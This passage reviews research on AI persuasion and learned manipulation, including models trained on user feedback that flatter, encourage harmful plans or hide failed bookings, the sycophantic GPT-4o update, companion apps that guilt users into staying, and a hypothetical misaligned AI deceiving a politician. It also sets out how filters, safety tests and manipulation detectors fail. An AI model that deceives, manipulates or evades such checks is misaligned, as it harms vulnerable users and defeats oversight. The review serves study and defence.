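A covert experiment on Reddit had a very different result. Researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post under false identities on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Linch reports that the accounts seem to have ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged similar arguments, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts lied freely, with one claiming to be a victim of rape and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

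The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch considers the study unethical but says this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either. The study is some evidence that AI can persuade people who aren't paid volunteers. But visitors to this forum have asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win the attention of people who would rather be left alone.

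Linch gives more weight to the low visible impact than to the experiments, and places today's AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beats champion debaters and professional canvassers. Much of the difference comes from how they define persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuaders who already had a listener, whereas Linch also counts capturing attention, building relationships and influencing large audiences.

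The same definition matters for predictions. If the share of people reached stays at 1.7%, a chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the average shift only from about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon exceed the best humans at social influence more broadly. Getting a stranger to reply to a text also takes persuasion, so a better system might reach more people. The midterms provide little sign of this so far, though that evidence covers only the systems campaigns chose to use.

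So far, the evidence supports Simon and Tadepalli on unsolicited political messages, but it applies less well to advice that people seek out. Someone who asks a chatbot which car to buy is already listening and has given it a chance to influence the choice. In the book-buying experiment, where everyone was looking for a recommendation, a chatbot instructed to promote certain titles tripled the share of people who chose one of them. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out recommendations by an AI that controls a platform, and the UBI experiment did not test them either.

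## Can a system learn to manipulate users without being told to?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told a chatbot what to promote or which side to argue. A chatbot can also learn manipulative habits that nobody asked for. The usual route is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of reply that scored well. Four steps lead from there to manipulation:

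1. The company bases the score on something users do, such as giving a thumbs-up, coming back the next day or buying a product.
2. Some users do this more often after flattery, guilt or a comforting falsehood.
3. The model's replies vary, and some happen to flatter. They score well with these users, so training makes flattery more common.
4. If conversations contain clues to which users respond to flattery, the model can learn to flatter only them.

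The model doesn't need a plan or a motive for this, though philosophers disagree about whether influence without intent counts as manipulation.

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to quit their job and start a risky business, and 2% of them are susceptible to flattery. The table gives invented figures for the share who would give each kind of reply a thumbs-up:

| How the chatbot replies | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average |
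|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 30% | 60% | 59.4% |
| With flattery to everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| With flattery to susceptible users only | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Flattering only the susceptible users raises the chatbot's average rating by 1.2 points, although flattering everyone would sharply lower it. A developer who looks only at the average would see a slightly better model. The model doesn't have to be certain who is susceptible, because with these numbers flattery gets more approval than honesty whenever the chance that a user is susceptible is above 40%.

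### The first demonstration

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed all four steps with simulated users. They took a small Llama model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
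|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant first experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

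The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family learned it too. At first, every simulated user rewarded it. The researchers then made only some users in the therapy chats susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions gave the model an easy clue by making them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held in a check without that description.

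One attempted remedy, mixing safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so it could have given a developer false confidence.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it classified as harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The model being trained stopped falsely claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies it could detect but missed subtler tactics that earned good ratings.

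Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests use general questions, which lack the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

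All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how those users would rate each reply. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a system that finds and exploits susceptible users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, the training was too unstable to increase the harm much.

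### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has published results from training on real people's reactions. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can mark a reply with a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

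| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from about 10 to 12.8 hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the most heavily trained version also learned to say goodbye to users who hadn't finished, sometimes in every reply.

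Safety scores also fell. The model that predicted hearts marked down some justified refusals and distinguished poorly between true and false replies. Han and colleagues' claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety fits the moderate version better than the one that produced the 28% gain.

These results confirm with real people that training on user reactions can produce behaviour nobody intended, though saying goodbye early is hardly manipulation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but the researchers did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. The evidence that systems can learn to do that still comes from simulations.

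A later Meta project aimed directly at engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers compared eight of them with the previous version in week-long randomised tests. Seven increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much, by up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount. Paid annotators' preferences provided most of the reward. Users' behaviour, such as whether they continued the chat within ten minutes, helped select training examples.

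The twelfth version failed with real users, who engaged 2.9% less deeply, even though the scoring model rated its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. Nie and colleagues now treat a figure above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to write replies that score well rather than replies people like. This helps the company avoid training that fails to engage users, but it doesn't protect users from harmful engagement. The team tracked response traits including emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not flattery. A week-long test also can't show whether people were later glad of the extra time they spent.

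### The flattering GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential.

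The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users in a trial of a ChatGPT update preferred the updated version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the updated version felt off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it launched the update because the user data was good.

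The episode fits the first three steps of the mechanism but not the fourth. The flattery was so widespread that users noticed it within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was also sycophantic, and that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much the training contributed.

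OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, but both groups are far too small to have much effect on an average rating. A company that judges its system by usage can even mistake harm for success. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though their problems may have caused the heavy use.

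### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

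In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, the chatbot role-played holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat with a companion, participants sent a farewell and received one of six replies:

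| Reply to the farewell | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Said it had one more thing to tell them | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Role-played grabbing their arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complained that it hadn't got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complained that they were leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begged them to stay because it needed them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

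The paper's headline figure is an "up to 14×" increase in engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people less than 90 seconds longer. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained much of the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

The study doesn't show that training on user behaviour produced the tactics in the apps. Designers may have asked for them, or the models may have imitated clingy characters in fiction. On some of the apps, users also create the characters. But the experiment shows that a reward for longer conversations would favour these tactics. Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations too soon because users tend to give hearts at the end. A companion rewarded for time spent could learn to say that it had one more thing to tell the user.

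### What advertising changes

Commercial pressure to increase engagement predates advertising in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that training on such signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

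Advertising makes engagement more valuable to OpenAI. Before ads, a free user's longer chats used computing power and brought in no money unless the user later subscribed. Now they also give the company more chances to show ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that less than 200 days after launch, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is still less than a dollar a year per weekly user, but the business is growing quickly, and OpenAI reported that it covered 89 countries by October.

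Ads also provide a new kind of feedback. A company can see whether a user bought something, as well as whether they gave a reply a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for advertisers to measure the effect of their ads. A company could use the same data to train a model to sell.

OpenAI's design for ads in ChatGPT limits this risk. To choose an ad, a language model interprets the conversation over several turns and the system runs an auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). This happens outside the system that writes the answers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026), so a sale doesn't have to reward the model that gives the advice.

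An indirect link remains if the company trains the model to give answers that bring people back, because return visits mean more chances to show ads. The link would be direct for a sponsored agent, which talks to the customer on behalf of a business. If the business trained the agent to make sales, all four steps could apply. None of this shows that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers.

### How persuasive could such systems become?

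*Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) argues that machine learning is well suited to persuasion because feedback is quick and plentiful. A developer can ask people what they think straight after a ten-minute chat, whereas it can take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million such chats.

Barnes also warned that developers could create the problem by accident, because training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. This happened four years later with the GPT-4o update.

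The essay acknowledges weaknesses in its argument: humans probably evolved to resist easy manipulation, what people say after a chat may not be what they believe, and data on lasting changes are harder to collect. Immediate answers are a poor substitute for such data, since less than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Training that rewards immediate agreement does not reward lasting change. But a company with regular users could measure their opinions or purchases weeks later and base the reward on those instead.

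*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the essay's main example, such an AI tries to convince a politician that a trusted adviser is disloyal.

The AI has given excellent advice for months, so the politician has learned to defer to it. The AI mentions its suspicion in its usual helpful tone. A think tank report and many emails from voters seem to confirm the suspicion, but the AI has influenced these too. When the politician asks for the case against the suspicion, the AI supplies only weak counterarguments, and the politician sees no reason to argue.

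In reply to the objection that truth will win out, the essay points to how long people have held false beliefs despite attempts to correct them. It adds that politicians who stop to check everything may lose to rivals who trust their AI. Its proposed safeguards include using competing AIs to expose each other's lies and preventing copies of one AI from sharing a large memory across government.

The conclusion depends heavily on pessimistic assumptions, which the essay states openly: the AI is trying hard to deceive, different AIs may collude, and nobody has taken precautions. No current experiment tests this scenario. The scenario also differs from learning to manipulate through user feedback, which requires only a badly chosen reward and no hidden goal. But both would be hard to detect, because the model trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with almost all users and the imagined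 AI tells the truth about almost everything.

### Can developers and customers prevent it?

Developers can measure manipulative behaviour and train against it, and have had some success. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced changes to training and the model's instructions. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. At Meta, reducing the weight on hearts was enough to prevent the repeated goodbyes.

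These successes involved behaviour that was easy to see once somebody looked for it. A test can catch targeted manipulation only if it includes the kinds of user the model has learned to target. The developer is best placed to choose those users because it can inspect the training conversations, which outsiders usually can't. Even then, the AI judges used by Williams and colleagues recognised open encouragement of harm much more reliably than subtle steering.

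Another objection is that manipulation is bad for business because users leave products they distrust. An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues partly supports this. Manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to stop using an app and to criticise it to others, and needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. But promising one more thing kept people longest, and only 4% of those who kept writing reacted negatively to it. A company that trained on both engagement and complaints could end up with a system that makes more of these promises and fewer needy appeals.

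Flattery can even make users loyal. Some complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, its remaining fans protested, according to Fortune (2026). They were only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or roughly 100,000 people a day by Fortune's estimate. The threat of losing customers therefore discourages manipulation that people recognise and dislike, but does little to prevent the kinds they enjoy or don't notice.

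## Do people notice, and what helps them resist?

Over the years, people learn how salespeople, advertisers and campaigners try to influence them. According to the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, this knowledge protects people once they recognise a tactic being used on them. The message then takes on a new meaning, and they may discount it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant listing that lacks a hygiene grade. One diner may take this for a glitch, while another may suspect that the restaurant is hiding a bad grade and eat elsewhere.

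People who recognise persuasion can resist it in several ways. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) distinguishes avoiding the message, contesting it, interpreting it in a biased way, and strengthening confidence in one's own view. The paper links contesting mainly to concern about deception, so people who don't suspect deception may see no reason to contest what they read.

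### Why a helpful assistant may not arouse suspicion

People expect a sales pitch from a car dealer, but they may not expect one from a chatbot, because they started the conversation to get help and much of what they get back is help. In experiments led by Louise Lu, participants read a message that argued against their view on a policy issue, and the researchers told some that AI had written it and others that a person had. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that people were more open to the same message when they thought it came from AI. They believed that AI had no intention to persuade, was not inherently biased and had access to a lot of information. The experiments measured openness to the other side, which isn't the same as a change of opinion.

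Conversation can also make people more suspicious. Gurney and colleagues asked participants to imagine choosing a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. People judged the restaurant more harshly, and were more likely to remember the omission, if they had heard a conversation about it than if they had seen a screenshot from a review site. This was true even when the other speaker was Google's voice assistant. But when a chatbot never mentions a product's drawback, the user has no clue that anything is missing, unlike a diner who asks for a grade and doesn't get one.

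### Harmful advice that people found helpful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an assistant works against its user. They gave 233 people three hypothetical problems, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product had a low price but needed a subscription whose cost would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

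The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third version had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Money: switched to a harmful option | Money: switched to the best option | Emotions: switched to a harmful option | Emotions: switched to the best option |
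|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Manipulation roughly doubled the share of harmful switches in decisions about money and tripled it in emotional ones. These effects were between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two percentages on which 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant's financial advice, but the effect sizes fit the 28.3% in the results.) The list of tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched, so a hidden goal was enough to produce the effect without it.

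Between 76% and 87% of people found the manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant in financial decisions and 87% in emotional ones. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned them in their comments. In financial decisions, 13% mentioned them with the manipulative assistant and 29% with the version that had the list of tactics. In emotional decisions, the shares were 8% and 10%. The tactics may have made the financial assistant's motives easier to notice, but each group had fewer than 40 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

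Some participants may have been suspicious without writing it down, so these figures probably understate how many noticed. Participants also had nothing to lose, because they were solving an imaginary person's problem and choosing among products without brand names. They might have been more careful with their own money. All three assistants had access to the participant's personality traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether this information helped the manipulative ones.

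### People argue less with AI

People may not bother to tell a chatbot that they disagree with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking either to an AI or to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

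People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Arguing strengthens people's beliefs by making them think of reasons for them, and these people argued less.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it was open to persuasion, when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, and when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

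Chatbots often can change their positions, contrary to the belief that they can't. In the debates run by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, the chatbot's position moved further than people's did. Telling users to argue back might therefore be an easy defence, and the experiment that gave people the goal of persuading is an early test of it. However, Tomaino's account doesn't give the size of these effects, and other evidence conflicts with them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognise that they are talking to an AI. Facts may matter more in a discussion of a conspiracy theory than in one about the best time to exercise, and the listener's attitude to the speaker may matter less.

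### Labels that identify AI

If people are less wary because they are talking to an AI, telling them that it is an AI is unlikely to make them more wary. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages that moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some messages had a label that named an AI or a human as the author, and others had no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but it had no significant effect on their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

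Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites studies in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or vaccine messages as less appealing, when a label attributed them to AI. But in another study it cites, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

A label has more time to influence people during a conversation, and EU law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. Others saw the same label with a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and an order to conceal its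 goal.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. It gave them hardly any new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. Labels could still be useful in a social media feed, where people may have no other way of knowing who wrote a post.

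The card with the instructions reduced the asymmetry by making the chatbot's aims more visible to users, who responded much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, reported arguing back more and considered the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their instructions. The disclosure works only if the organisation behind the chatbot tells the truth, and people who saw such cards every day might stop reading them.

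### A general warning

Users rarely see a chatbot's instructions, so *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. It explained in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. The 3,208 American participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and each model tried to change their view.

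The warning reduced how much people's attitudes changed by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and more than 3 in the second. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the model would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The percentage may even be too low. The models usually argued against a person's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if no one has persuaded them. Some of the attitude change would therefore have happened anyway, and a warning can't prevent that. On the other hand, participants read the warning just before the conversation, and a notice that a user clicked away months ago would probably do less.

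Warnings didn't protect people from biased writing suggestions in the experiments led by Williams-Ceci, and in the book-buying experiment a warning combined with "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect. The political experiments may have turned out differently because everyone in them already had an opinion to defend. A person looking for a thriller has no such opinion, and knowing that the chatbot favours some books doesn't tell them which book they would have chosen without it.

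### Resistance to accurate information

A defence against persuasion can also make people resist a chatbot that is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

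This version reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the mistaken belief entirely fell from 34% to 22%. Those who had read the message wrote and argued more, with little sign that they just dismissed what the chatbot wrote. Tomaino found this kind of active resistance lacking in conversations with AI, but here it protected misconceptions. People also trusted AI chatbots less afterwards and were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions. A politician who wants supporters to keep a false belief could therefore benefit from calling chatbots biased.

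The value of a defence depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a person has ten conversations that each move them 10 points, eight towards the truth and two away from it, for a net gain of 60 points. A warning that halved every shift would reduce the gain to 30, while one that halved only the misleading shifts would raise it to 70. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about persuasion on contested political questions, where it is harder to tell which shifts are improvements. They did not test whether the warning would also weaken accurate corrections.

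### Exposing tactics as they happen

A more selective defence would warn people only when a chatbot does something manipulative. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such an interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants asked an AI for advice on a topic they chose from a short list, and the AI secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply they received had a small tag under it naming the kind of pressure. They could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

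People with this interface moved 78% less towards the AI's goal. But the interface could read the tactic and hidden aim the AI chose when planning each reply, so it didn't have to detect them. No ordinary user could read that plan. When two researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11).

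The 78% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group received only the first warning. That warning alone may have produced much of the effect, since a few sentences of general warning halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Participants also discussed statements they had been unsure of or disagreed with, and they might respond differently on a subject they cared about.

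### An assistant that answers only to the user

A separate AI assistant could monitor the conversation for the user. It could reduce the asymmetry in speed, for example by checking 37 factual claims while the user is still reading the first few. It could also help the user recognise persuasion tactics, although it wouldn't have access to the chatbot's instructions.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a simple warning system, a cartoon dog that sat beside the chat and barked when a second language model detected a manipulative pattern. The dog named the suspected pattern and asked the user to reconsider, but didn't tell them what to choose. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use such patterns. For instance, it warmly described one option as "a boutique gem" and gave the alternative a single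 plain sentence.

Without the dog, people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. With warnings they could dismiss, the rate fell to 53.7%. When people had to write a response before they could continue, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either figure. Teaching people about the patterns beforehand didn't significantly reduce the rate. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

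Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was especially hard to resist. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed the recommendation that came with it 77% of the time. People who got warnings weren't detectably more aware of manipulation afterwards, so a warning may help someone make a better choice without teaching them to spot the next attempt.

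The detector's labels matched the script for about 80% of the chatbot's messages. A detector that flagged nothing would have matched it for 64%, because only 10 of the 28 messages contained a scripted pattern. Most of the errors were false alarms, which could lead users to ignore the detector. Its task was also easier than that of the detector Smith and colleagues abandoned, since the scripted patterns were fairly obvious. A company that wanted to avoid detection could train its chatbot against this detector.

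Users would also have to trust the assistant, which would see everything they tell the chatbot. An assistant that was run by the chatbot's maker or earned money from advertisers could add to the problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model partly so that later versions could run on the user's own device. Even an honest assistant would see only one person's conversations, so it couldn't tell whether other people were getting different advice.

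### Showing users what the system thinks of them

A dashboard would reduce the asymmetry in knowledge and memory by showing users what the system has stored and inferred about them, when, and from which conversation, and letting them correct or delete it. For example, a user might replace the entry "loves Nirvana" with "was looking for a present". ChatGPT's editable memory summary is a partial version of this.

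Such a dashboard could fail in several ways:

- It may show only the written profile. A model also forms an impression of the user from the current conversation, and this may appear nowhere on the screen.
- A deleted inference can come back. If someone deletes their occupation but keeps asking about their work, the system can infer it again.
- Corrections make the profile more accurate, which could help a persuader as well as the user.
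- People may not look at it. In early interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that participants rarely used a detailed side panel about the chatbot's tactics because it contained too much. They preferred short tags next to the messages.

There seems to be no experiment on whether seeing or editing a user model makes people harder to persuade. Monteiro and colleagues came closest when they showed 18 ChatGPT users what software had inferred from their chats, but they measured accuracy and comfort, not persuasion. An experiment could randomly give some users a full dashboard and others only the existing summary, then compare how much the same persuader sways each group.

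### Turning off memory and sensing

An option to use a chatbot without memory or sensors would reduce the same two parts of the asymmetry more directly. The rest of the service would have to work just as well, or people could get worse answers in exchange for privacy. Turning these features off would also have to stop the company from collecting the data, not just hide it from the chatbot, or people could think they had more privacy than they did.

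Turning off memory doesn't make a user anonymous, because a chatbot can still infer facts such as country or gender from the new conversation. Similarly, a system without a heart-rate sensor can still react to an irritated reply.

This option would probably weaken political persuasion only slightly, since personal information added so little to it in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The benefit could be larger for people with a long chat history. In the very small study by Wei and colleagues, switching off the sensing of heart rate and pupils made a larger difference, and telling people about it may have done so too.

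### Shorter and slower answers

Limits on length and pace address the asymmetry in speed, and they have the strongest evidence of any change to the system itself. In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits eliminated the AI's lead over coached champion debaters.

Such limits would remove useful claims from a doctor's chatbot as well as persuasive ones from a campaign's, so regulators would have to decide which conversations count as persuasion. A company could also spread its case over more messages or days, which the experiment didn't test. Users can set their own limit by asking for answers of no more than 50 words, but the chatbot would still determine what to include, and it might drop the caveats first.

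### Audits that replay the same prompts

None of these tools lets a user see what the system tells other people. An outside auditor could find out by creating test accounts that are identical except for one trait, sending each the same prompts many times, and comparing the answers. Repetition is necessary because a chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance. This would reduce the asymmetry in pooled experience and might reveal aims that no single answer shows.

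Suppose a travel chatbot recommends a sponsor's hotel in a share *p*₁ of its answers to most people and *p*₂ of its answers to people who seem lonely. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about this many answers for each type of account:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*n* is about 290 if the shares are 20% and 30%, and about 6,500 if they are 20% and 22%. An auditor's software could collect that many answers quickly.

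The auditor also has to test the right kinds of user. The model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained gave harmful advice only to the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible to it. An auditor who tried 100 random profiles would have an 87% chance of including at least one such user (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But one or two bad results would hardly change the average over 100 profiles, so the auditor would have to examine each profile's results separately. An invented profile may also lack the months of intimate conversation that reveal someone as vulnerable. Volunteers could donate their real conversation histories, but they would give up some privacy.

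Replaying whole conversations is harder, because a different first answer leads to a different second question. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving each account the same conversation up to a certain point and comparing only the next reply. A company might also recognise test accounts and treat them better than real ones.

Parts of this method have worked. De Freitas and colleagues sent simulated farewells to companion apps and identified which apps used manipulative replies. They compared apps with each other, though, and did not check whether an app treated different users differently. Velez and colleagues suggested repeated questioning to catch political slant but did not test it.

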